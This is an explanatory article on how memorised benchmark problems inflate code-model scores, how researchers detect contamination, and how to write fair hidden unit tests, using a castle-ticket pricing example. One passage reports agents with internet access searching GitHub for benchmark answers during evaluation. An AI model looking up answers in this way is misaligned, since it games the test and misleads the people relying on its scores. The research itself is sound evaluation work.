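Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word four lines and a comment that the gold patch deleted from Astropy, a library for astronomers. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so the quotation proves that the model had seen that code but not that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks, but didn't say how many. It also questioned the models the same way about SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. Signs of contamination were rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 was simply giving the other models the answers.

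In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is. They had people split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and reveal them to a model one at a time, starting with the vaguest. After every reply, they checked whether the model had mentioned anything specific to the task that wasn't yet in the prompt. Every model they tested did so for more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, or described the idea behind the fix, which a good programmer might guess from a detailed issue. For actual lines of the patch or details of the tests, which are much harder to guess, the figure was over 18%.

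Questioning a model can show that it has seen a problem, but a failure to recall the problem is only weak evidence that it hasn't. If GPT-5 had asked differently, Gemini might not have produced the Django patch, but it would have been just as contaminated. A model might also recall nothing when asked about a task by number, yet still find the fix more easily when given the code because it has seen the task before.

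### Measuring overlap with the reference solution

One can compare the answers a model gave in the test with the reference solutions, without asking it any further questions. This takes little extra work because the answers already exist, and it works for any model.

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) checked whether models had already seen the tasks in a benchmark that requires them to build a whole program from a written specification. The specifications and hidden tests are new, but each of the 186 tasks is modelled on a real GitHub project, typically with over 7,000 lines of code. A model might therefore write out the project from memory, though it could not download the code because it had no internet access.

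Their measure breaks the model's code into every possible sequence of 12 consecutive tokens, and does the same with the original project. If G is the collection of sequences from the model and R the collection from the original, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

which is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the original. A file of 100 tokens has 89 such sequences. Changing one token in the middle spoils 12 of them and leaves a containment of 87%. Changing every twelfth token, eight in all, brings it down to zero.

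These were the results for the 13 models, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight others | 33.3% or less | 0 | 0 |

Two programmers working independently from the same specification are very unlikely to write programs of this size that share three quarters of their 12-token sequences, so the highest figures are good evidence of memorisation.

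Surprisingly, the copying didn't help much. Ding and colleagues compared the tasks above 50% with the rest for the top three models. The success rate on those tasks was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. The group has only 25 tasks, so even the 9.6-point difference is about one standard error. One possible reason is that a program must pass every test for the task to count as solved, so one missing feature makes it fail. Containment doesn't account for missing features because it divides by the length of the model's code, so a model that copied one file perfectly and left out the others would score 100%.

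*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, uses a different measure and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It takes only answers that passed and compares the lines they added with those added by the gold patch. The measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of lines found in both divided by the number of distinct lines found in either. On refactoring tasks, where the model reorganises code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that involved writing new unit tests, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.11.

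Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reciting the gold patch would produce many similarities close to 1, and take the averages to mean that the models wrote most of the code themselves. They add that this doesn't prove the absence of contamination. The averages are also weaker evidence than they seem. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the refactoring answers as sharing a third to a half of their lines with the gold patch, but two patches of equal length share about half their lines at a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 and about two thirds at 0.51. An average can also be low even when a few answers are perfect copies. In *E2E-SWE*, Opus 5 exceeded 75% containment on only 10 of 186 tasks.

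In refactoring, however, even a two-thirds overlap with the gold patch may not mean that the model has seen the problem before. Many of these tasks consist of moving existing code, so any good answer will contain the same lines as the gold patch. Nearly two thirds of the tasks also prescribe the new code's interface, including the names that other parts of the program will use. Writing a unit test leaves the programmer far more choice, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.1 probably reflects the kind of task more than memorization.

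The prompt can even contain the whole answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent had written for SWE-bench and found that the issue included the complete solution in 32.67% of cases, for example because the person reporting a fault had also worked out how to fix it. Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues found four attempts in which a model had searched GitHub's files, though all four failed.

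The opposite error, taking low containment as proof that a model hasn't seen a problem, is just as easy to make. A model that learned one of the two vowel-counting functions in the previous section and wrote the other would have a containment of zero. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may remember the idea behind a fix and express it in different code. This is even more likely with agents, because they revise their work many times before submitting it. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 61.2% of the *E2E-SWE* tasks and never exceeds 14.4% containment, so it isn't reciting the original projects, but it may still remember how they work.

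### Combining the methods

No single method is reliable, so some researchers combine them. Wu and colleagues ask first whether a project was in the training data, and then whether the project already contained the fix when the model's developer collected that data.

For the first part, they look for pieces of code that occur several times in the project but rarely anywhere else. They show the model the beginning of such a piece and check whether it can supply a particular missing word that the context doesn't give away. A model that has never seen the project will still be right now and then. Suppose it is right with probability P₀ on each of n questions. The chance of at least k correct answers is then

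p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

For example, with P₀ = 0.1 and 20 questions, a model that hadn't seen the project would get six or more right about one time in 90. The formula assumes the questions are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project, so Wu and colleagues remove questions that resemble each other.

The second part, which doesn't involve the model, checks whether the public version of the project from just before the training cutoff contains the fix. If the code has changed too much to compare, the project's code is inserted into the faulty program and the task's unit tests are run. If the tests pass, the project contained an equivalent fix.

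Wu and colleagues tested this method on three open models whose training data is known, using six sets of bug-fixing tasks. Given a random contaminated task and a random clean one, the method ranks the contaminated one higher about 90% of the time, and it flags fewer than 10% of clean tasks. It needs only the model's text output, but it detects contamination and not memorisation.

To find out whether a model relies on memory, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguise the project. They reword the issue, reorder functions within files and rewrite the code around the fault without changing its behaviour. They also rename everything in the project, so that Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. They run the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that the fault remains and everything else still works. A model that understands the code should still be able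 to fix the fault. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates of the four models they tested fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect.

The disguise might simply make the code harder to read, for example by giving the name `LedgerSuite` to something that queries a database. To check this, they repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' training cutoffs. The disguise didn't lower the success rates on those tasks, although the models needed more steps to navigate the code. The drop on SWE-bench Verified is therefore probably due to lost familiarity, though perhaps more with the project as a whole than with a particular fix. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would also do worse if everything in it were renamed.

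## Which conclusions about code models does memorisation distort?

People draw four kinds of conclusion from benchmark scores: how capable a model is, which of two models is better, how fast models are improving, and whether a treatment (a new prompt, tool or training method) changes what a model does. Memorisation can distort all four, but under different conditions. For instance, badly inflated scores may still rank models correctly.

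### How able a model is

Suppose a share s of a benchmark's problems were in a model's training data, and the model solves a fraction a of those and a fraction u of the rest. Its score is then s·a + (1 − s)·u. It would solve only a fraction u of new problems of the same kind, so the score is too high by s·(a − u). For example, if half the problems were in its training data, and it solves 90% of those and 40% of the others, it scores 65%, which is 25 points too high.

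The excess is zero if the model does no better on problems it has seen than on problems it hasn't. This can happen even when a model copies a lot, as Ding and colleagues found with whole programs.

How much a model gains from exposure depends on what exactly it saw. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, compared four settings: the training data contains only the problem, only the solution, both but in separate places, or both together. They tested two large models, LLaMA (33 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), on translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and describing existing code. For each test they took 100 examples from the models' published training data, and people wrote any part that was supposed to be new. They then made a control version of each example by changing parts of the names in it,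 such as `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. The scores on the contaminated examples differed from those on the controls as follows:

| In the training data | Tasks tested | Relative difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | Translating, describing | −3.95% to +3.41% |
| Solution only | Translating, writing | −9.19% to +1.29% |
| Both, separately | Translating | −7.60% to +4.65% |
| Both, together | Writing | +5.62% to +21.82% |
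| Both, together | Describing | +6.50% to +18.43% |

Only the examples that paired a problem with its solution produced a statistically significant rise. Copies of HumanEval have this form, because the description is directly above the code.

The study also covered two much smaller models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which the researchers trained from scratch with test examples deliberately mixed in. After ordinary fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples per task, none of the four contamination settings raised the scores significantly. Without fine-tuning, paired examples clearly improved GPT-2's results. One of its scores for writing Java was 14.55 with contamination and 5.77 without. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the effect was visible for the first few passes through the data and then faded. Later training can therefore erase the benefit of earlier contamination, at least in a small model.

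These results are limited evidence about unit-test scores, because Yang, Lin and colleagues measured how closely the output resembled a reference text, without running the code. The largest relative gain, 21.82%, was a rise from 4.72 to 5.75 on a scale of 100. Changing the names also seems to have shifted some scores by itself. When LLaMA translated Python functions whose Java versions it had seen separately, it scored 24.80, against 26.54 for the controls. That gap is many times the variation between runs, yet its reported p-value is 1.000, so only rises must have been tested for. However, scores rose in all 16 comparisons with paired examples. The effect on a famous benchmark could also be larger, since many people have copied HumanEval, whereas an ordinary function may occur only once in the training data.

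The best estimates for realistic tasks come from Wu and colleagues, who applied their BenchChecker method to 159 leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of a similar benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. They removed every task whose fix was probably in the model's training data. The best entry using Claude 4 solved 76.8% of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 70.1% of the 174 that remained. On Multi-SWE-bench, the leading entry's score fell from 28.9% to 20.7%.

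Wu and colleagues also report that memory matters more for difficult bugs, because the success rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20% of their original value on tasks that take a programmer one to four hours. Only 25 or fewer of the 42 such tasks remained. The leading entry solved 9 of its 25 and would have solved 11 at its original rate, so this finding rests on a couple of tasks per entry. The remaining tasks are also not a random sample. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so a task usually counts as clean because the project later removed or rewrote the fix. Bugs in code that programmers keep rewriting may be harder for other reasons.

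### Which of two models is better

Inflation changes the order of two models only if one of them benefits more than the other. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

| | Seen problems | Unseen problems | Benchmark with half its problems seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Model A leads by 10 points on the benchmark, but model B leads by 10 points on the problems that neither has seen. A scores 50 points higher on problems it has seen, while B scores only 10 points higher. If both gained equally, B would lead on the benchmark too. The ranking also depends on the share of benchmark problems the models have seen. If they had seen a quarter of them, both would score 52.5%, and if they had seen fewer, B would lead.

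Large differences of this kind seem to be uncommon. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. A model that had memorised the original wording should lose its advantage on the paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When newly generated questions replaced the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

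A method that couldn't detect memorisation would give the same result, so Xiao and Cheng tested theirs on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. When scored on paraphrased questions, two of these models dropped 17 and 10 places in the ranking for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a simulation, the ranking changed appreciably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions. Among the real models, 95% of the estimated advantages were 3.5 points or less.

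None of the four benchmarks tests programming. The models also ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Even a change of one place matters to someone choosing between the two best models. The results for code are mixed. Riddell and colleagues found that the ranking of their models stayed the same when they excluded problems the models had already seen, but Matton and colleagues found that some models rank lower on LBPP than on the older benchmarks.

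In the figures from Wu and colleagues, removing contaminated tasks also has mixed effects on rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten entries keep their order, apart from near-ties. On Multi-SWE-bench, an entry using OpenAI's o1 rises from seventh place to fourth, and one using DeepSeek-R1 falls from third to joint sixth. However, only one or two tasks separate most of these entries, and o1 had 71 clean tasks while most of the others had 58.

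### How fast models improve

Contamination exaggerates the improvement between generations of models if later models benefit from it more. If every generation benefited equally, each score would be too high but the improvement in points would be correct. Comparisons on HumanEval are prone to exaggerating improvement because Codex's training data predates the benchmark, while later models' training data includes material from after its release.

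OpenAI made the same complaint about SWE-bench Verified when it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company argued that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The 31 nearly impossible tasks from the previous section that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best score rose in those six months.

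Over a longer period the error probably ran the other way. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are older than any of the models tested on it, so even the earliest scores were inflated. These are the results for the best entry using each model, calculated from the counts that Wu and colleagues published:

| Model | Release | All tasks | Clean tasks | Contaminated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 25.8% |
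| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 67.3% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

From GPT-4 to ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, the score rose by 56 points on all tasks and by 62 points on clean ones, so contamination hid some of the progress. The comparison is rough because each model has its own set of clean tasks and the software around the models also improved.

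Newer models solve far more clean tasks, and Wu and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that these models generalise better. But the table doesn't show that newer models rely less on memory, because a model that already solves three quarters of the clean tasks has little left to gain from it. Exposure seems to have let GPT-4 solve about 15% of the tasks it would otherwise have failed, and Doubao-Seed about 25%. The second figure is very uncertain, because the difference it is based on is only about 1.6 standard errors.

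These errors matter for safety because developers use capability scores to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting these coding abilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks. If developers misjudge the rate of progress, they could introduce safeguards too late.

### Whether a treatment changes behaviour

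To test a treatment, researchers usually run the same model on the same problems with and without it. Contamination is present in both runs, but its effect cancels out only if the treatment works equally well on seen and unseen problems. There are two common reasons why it might not.

Memorisation can hide the effect of a change such as a new prompt, because a model may recall the same answer with or without the change. Suppose a new prompt raises the success rate by 10 points on problems that a model has to work out, but the model recalls the answers to half the benchmark whatever the prompt. The measured effect is then 5 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many problems, so researchers running a small study would probably report that the prompt makes no difference.

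An experiment in mathematics shows that a model can recall a memorised answer even when much of the question is missing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut off the last 40% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and gave the rest to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most problems can't be solved without their endings, yet the model answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.0% on a newer set of problems. Using MATH-500 to test whether the model needs complete instructions would therefore badly underestimate the effect of leaving them out.

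The other possibility is that a treatment only triggers recall, so scores improve even though the model has learned nothing. The same study examined a result from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Several groups had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with a reward given at random half the time, regardless of the answer. The same training did little for Meta's Llama 3.1, or made it worse. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

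They then generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, which could not have been in any model's training data. On these, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new, and random rewards might encourage habits that help with word problems but not with long calculations. Training with each kind of reward and testing on new word problems would separate the two explanations. Part of the gain also came from prompt format, because the untrained model already did much better with a different one.

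Training data can create a false effect more directly if it contains copies of the benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and separately on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% with the first mixture and 53.3% with the second, although the second was slightly smaller. On two of the benchmarks, the model trained on the second mixture also beat one trained on 1.2 million clean examples. A researcher who didn't know about the copies would recommend the second mixture. The evol-instruct data that raised a model's HumanEval score but not its LBPP score may be an accidental example of the same effect in programming.

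Some treatment effects can still be measured on contaminated benchmarks. One such treatment is the agent framework, the software that lets a model search a project, edit files and run tests. Wu and colleagues found that contamination inflated scores by similar amounts across frameworks that used the same model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best framework in the top ten beat the worst by 6.4 points on all SWE-bench Verified tasks and by 8.0 points on the clean ones. One would expect the gap to widen on clean tasks if memorisation had been hiding part of it, although 8.0 points is only 14 tasks.

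### Do low scores and consistent gains rule contamination out?

Researchers who test a treatment on an old benchmark sometimes argue that their own results show contamination to be harmless. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) make this argument in *ASAD* about a debugging system in which a main agent examines each bug and decides how many specialised agents to assign to it. They tested the system on three public benchmarks. On the hardest, Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects that dates from 2014, its success rate was nearly three times that of ordinary prompting.

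They give three reasons for thinking that memorisation played little part. Earlier research found limited memorisation in newer models. The highest success rate on Defects4J was 32.5%, whereas models that retrieved memorised fixes should have scored nearly 100%. The system also improved results at every level of difficulty, which they say contamination would not have produced.

The earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024), measured how well models predict the code in the corrected files. CodeGen-Multi, an old model, reproduced 82% of the five-token sequences it was tested on in Defects4J. For Llama 3.1, Defects4J was only slightly more predictable than a newer set of Java bugs. But every model showed the most signs of memorisation on Defects4J, and Ramos and colleagues warn that a low rate of exact matches doesn't prove that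 a model hasn't memorised the code. In one case Llama 3.1 wrote the right code with an extra line break, which counted as a miss.

They also did not test DeepSeek-V3, on which Majdoub and colleagues based most of their detailed analysis. Wu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where it succeeded on 42.0% of all tasks and 26.4% of the clean ones. Although that is a different benchmark, the result gives little reason to assume that the model is free of the problem.

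Low scores rule out only the extreme case in which a model remembers every fix and can always use it. A model that recalled a fifth of the fixes and worked out 16% of the others would score about 33%. GPT-4 solved only 95 of the 368 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes had probably been in its training data. Its overall score on the benchmark's 500 tasks was low, at 22.4%, but still nearly twice its score on clean tasks.

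Models can fail to use a fix from their training data because they don't identify where it belongs. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that all of the top ten entries failed even though the training data contained the fix. In 16 of them, the model changed the wrong part of the program. One bug in Django needed a new line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the model rewrote a function that prepares time zones for a particular database.

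This also weakens the argument from consistent gains. A system that is better at locating bugs would help a model apply the fixes it remembers, raising its scores on contaminated tasks. Extra attempts would have the same effect. If a model recalls a certain fix one time in five, three independent attempts raise its chance of success from 20% to 49%, provided that tests identify the correct fix. ASAD uses more agents and more rounds of revision on harder bugs, so recall could produce gains at every level of difficulty. The gains over fixed teams were also not entirely consistent, as a version of ASAD with a fixed team fixed more bugs in three of the eight combinations of benchmark and difficulty.

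The comparison of frameworks on SWE-bench Verified suggests that much of ASAD's improvement could still be real. To find out, one would have to measure the improvement separately on bugs whose fixes the models had not seen, such as bugs reported after their training cutoffs.

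## How is a programming assignment written so that unit tests grade it fairly?

The most direct way to get problems that a model hasn't seen is to write them. Authored tasks are tasks that a person writes for an evaluation, along with their solutions and tests. They are only useful if the tests grade solutions correctly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. A task is therefore invalid if its tests are strict enough to reject a correct solution or loose enough to accept an incorrect one.

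Here is an invented assignment in the format of a HumanEval problem:

```python
def group_price(ages):
    """Return the total price, in euros, for a group visiting a castle.

    ages lists the visitors' ages in whole years. It is never empty.
    Each visitor pays 1 euro per year of age, up to a maximum of 20 euros.
    In a group of five or more, the oldest visitor enters free. If several
    visitors share the highest age, only one of them enters free.

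    >>> group_price([8, 35])
    28
    >>> group_price([3, 7, 10, 15, 40, 42])
    55
    """
```

### The specification

The two pricing rules are deliberately odd. If children paid half price, as in many beginners' exercises, a model could write the usual program while making little use of the description. Each step is still easy, but few ticket offices charge by the year or let the oldest visitor in free, so the model has to follow the description.

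Most of the other details settle questions that would otherwise have several reasonable answers. Without the last sentence, a program could reasonably let two 80-year-old twins in free. If the list could be empty, one programmer might return 0 and another report an error. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found such gaps in HumanEval, where a description may omit, for example, that a number must be positive. They added explicit input conditions, such as `assert n > 0`, to 83 of the 164 problems and discarded any test input that violated them.

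The signature fixes the function's name, because the tests have to call it. *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (Croft and England, 2020) describes automatically marked tests for a first-year programming course with about 280 students. Before they submit an answer for marking, the students can check without penalty that they have spelled the function's name correctly. A model that gets only one attempt has no such check, so the prompt must give the name.

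A specification can also reveal too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) defines four levels of disclosure. The first is the interface, such as the name `group_price`. The second is the contract, which states what the program should do, such as let the oldest visitor in free. The third is the mechanism ("find the highest price in the list and remove it"), and the fourth is a description that a reader could turn into code with little thought. The castle assignment stops at the second level, which leaves the programming to the model.

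### The reference solution and the hidden tests

The author then writes a reference solution:

```python
def visitor_price(age):
    return min(age, 20)

def group_price(ages):
    prices = [visitor_price(age) for age in ages]
    if len(ages) >= 5:
        prices.remove(max(prices))
    return sum(prices)
```

The program lists each visitor's price, removes the highest if there are at least five visitors, and adds up the rest. Older visitors never pay less than younger ones, so the highest price is always the oldest visitor's.

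This is a first draft of the hidden tests, where `solution` is the file containing the submitted answer:

```python
from solution import group_price, visitor_price

def test_maximum():
    assert visitor_price(21) == 20

def test_group_of_four():
    assert group_price([10, 20, 30, 40]) == 70

def test_larger_group():
    assert group_price([15, 7, 9, 15, 3, 8]) == 42
```

Whoever writes the tests should work out the expected results by hand from the assignment's description. If the expected results come from running the reference solution instead, any wrong output it produces will be graded as correct. For larger tasks, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) goes further and has separate authors write the tests and the reference solution from the same specification, in separate workspaces.

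Some tests have to be hidden because a program could otherwise pass by containing a list of the expected answers. Croft and England calculated that, on a question about average word length, a student could earn 30% of the marks with an if-statement containing the answers to the three visible tests. Adding a pointless loop, to satisfy the checks that the student had used one, would raise this to 60%. The remaining 40% depends on two hidden tests. Code benchmarks usually give no partial credit, so a program that fails a single hidden test gets no marks for the problem.

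An assignment's tests can be hidden, but its specification must state the rules they check. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that must read two file formats, JSON and CSV. A hidden test may use any valid JSON file, including one the model has never seen, but it may not require a third format that the specification doesn't mention.

The tests then need two quick checks. The reference solution must pass every test, and an empty answer, which defines the function but does nothing, must fail. Dan and colleagues applied both checks to all 642 tasks in their benchmark, and Croft and England's software can rerun the teacher's reference solution after every change to the tests. The castle assignment passes both checks even though its tests are unfair.

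### A test that is too strict

Another programmer might write this:

```python
def group_price(ages):
    total = sum(min(age, 20) for age in ages)
    if len(ages) >= 5:
        total -= min(max(ages), 20)
    return total
```

This program always gives the right price, but it fails all three tests. The tests import `visitor_price`, a function named in the reference solution but not in the specification, and Python stops with an error when the import fails. The two quick checks couldn't catch this, because the reference solution contains the function and the empty answer is supposed to fail.

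To repair the fault, the author removes `visitor_price` from the import line and tests the same rule through the function that the specification names:

```python
from solution import group_price

def test_maximum():
    assert group_price([21]) == 20
```

Mentioning `visitor_price` in the specification would also make the test fair, but it would dictate how to divide up the program, which has nothing to do with ticket prices. People writing new tasks can change the test instead. Dan and colleagues, who were repairing an existing benchmark, had a rule against editing tests to fit the instructions. They added missing requirements to the instructions, and discarded a task if doing so would have given away the solution.

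They also had a good way to find such faults. After one engineer edited the instructions, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the new text alone. The team accepted the edit only if this program passed the hidden tests. This check would have exposed the import line in the castle assignment, unless the second engineer happened to name a function `visitor_price`.

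### A test that is too loose

To find out whether the tests are too loose, the author can write programs that are wrong on purpose. Programmers call the automated version mutation testing. Liu and colleagues describe it as making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `≤`, and checking whether any test fails. Here are six wrong versions of `group_price`, with their results on the repaired tests:

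| Version | `[21]` | `[10, 20, 30, 40]` | `[15, 7, 9, 15, 3, 8]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 20 | 70 | 42 |
| No maximum price | 21 | 100 | 42 |
| Oldest free in groups of four or more | 20 | 50 | 42 |
| Deducts €20 whatever the oldest would pay | 20 | 70 | 37 |
| Lets the last visitor in the list in free | 20 | 70 | 49 |
| Lets everyone of the highest age in free | 20 | 70 | 27 |
| Oldest free only in groups of six or more | 20 | 70 | 42 |

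The tests catch the first five mistakes, four of which would have passed both visible examples. They miss the last, because the author tested groups of four and six but not of five, the size at which the rule begins. One more test repairs this:

```python
def test_group_of_five():
    assert group_price([4, 6, 8, 10, 12]) == 28
```

The faulty version returns 40. Measuring code coverage would not have revealed the gap, because the earlier tests already ran every line of the reference solution, both with and without the discount.

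Some changes do not introduce a mistake. For example, the author could write the maximum as "if the age is below 20, pay the age, otherwise pay 20". Replacing "below 20" with "20 or below" does not change the result, because a 20-year-old pays €20 either way. No test can distinguish the two versions, so the author does not need to add one.

### How often tests reject correct answers

The fault with `visitor_price` occurs in real benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the issue is a request to add type information to the diagrams that Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw of that code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a solution that doesn't define it fails at the import line.

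OpenAI gave this example in February 2026, in the same article that described how it questioned models about the benchmark. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

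The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, and a task that can't be solved fairly will always look difficult. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark if all the others were sound. That is still a lot for tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 by having three experts review each one.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to estimate how many of the 500 tasks have tests that are too strict. Each model was given a task's description and tests and asked whether competent developers could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. The method flagged a task only if both models answered yes, which happened for 23% of the tasks. On tasks that people had already assessed, it caught 89% of those with tests that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of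 the sound ones.

In one flagged task, Django's date selector crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the crash be fixed, but the test requires the result to be exactly `0-0-0`. A program fails if it returns the date as entered, which is how the selector already treats other invalid dates. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the same task. Its method grades solutions against a list of criteria instead of running tests, so it would give credit for a different way of handling the crash.

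The 30 best entries on the leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To see whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the excessive requirements and then regraded 2,186 rejected patches. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the entries' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some of these patches may still have been wrong, because loosening any test makes more programs pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches also passed.

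Tests that require details the assignment doesn't state also worsen the effect of contamination, because a model can pass them by remembering those details, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter.

In its February article, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

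OpenAI attributes many of the faults to where the tasks came from. Both benchmarks consist of tasks mined from projects whose contributors wrote the descriptions and tests while working together, often after long discussions. They wrote the tests to confirm that one particular change works, not to judge solutions from outside the project. OpenAI therefore called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models.

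Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. That total includes 247 tasks with defects in the grading software or its environment. Only 141 tasks, or 19%, had an unstated requirement as their main fault. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the benchmark as too strict. Their judges flag any test that fixes one choice among several, even if nearly every programmer would make that choice, whereas Dan and colleagues count each task once, under its main fault. Both the 19% and 35% estimates are much larger than the few percentage points that often separate two leading models.

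### How often tests accept wrong answers

HumanEval's main fault was that its tests passed some incorrect programs. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, which doesn't keep its elements in order in Python. The program still passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem.

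Liu and colleagues published HumanEval+ in 2023 to catch such errors. They had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each problem and then varied these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For every input, they compared the model's result with that of a reference solution. Nearly all the scores of the 26 models they tested fell. These were the results for four of the best, in per cent, with one answer per problem:

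| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

Phind-CodeLlama was three problems behind ChatGPT on the original tests and six ahead on the new ones. Loose tests can therefore change a ranking even without contamination, although the differences here are small.

Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, three were too slow, and ten had faulty logic. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests for that problem used such a date, so the mistake went unnoticed. If OpenAI had generated more tests by running this solution, a test that used December 31 would have failed every correct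 program.

A good set of tests can be small. HumanEval+ has hundreds of tests per problem, but Liu and colleagues looked for smaller sets that would work almost as well. When they chose tests only to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its 88.4% on the original HumanEval. Its score fell to 82.9% with tests chosen to catch mistakes automatically inserted into the reference solution, and to 78.7% with about 14 tests per problem chosen to catch wrong answers from other models. This suggests that real wrong answers from a few models are more useful for choosing a new assignment's tests than mechanical changes to the reference solution.

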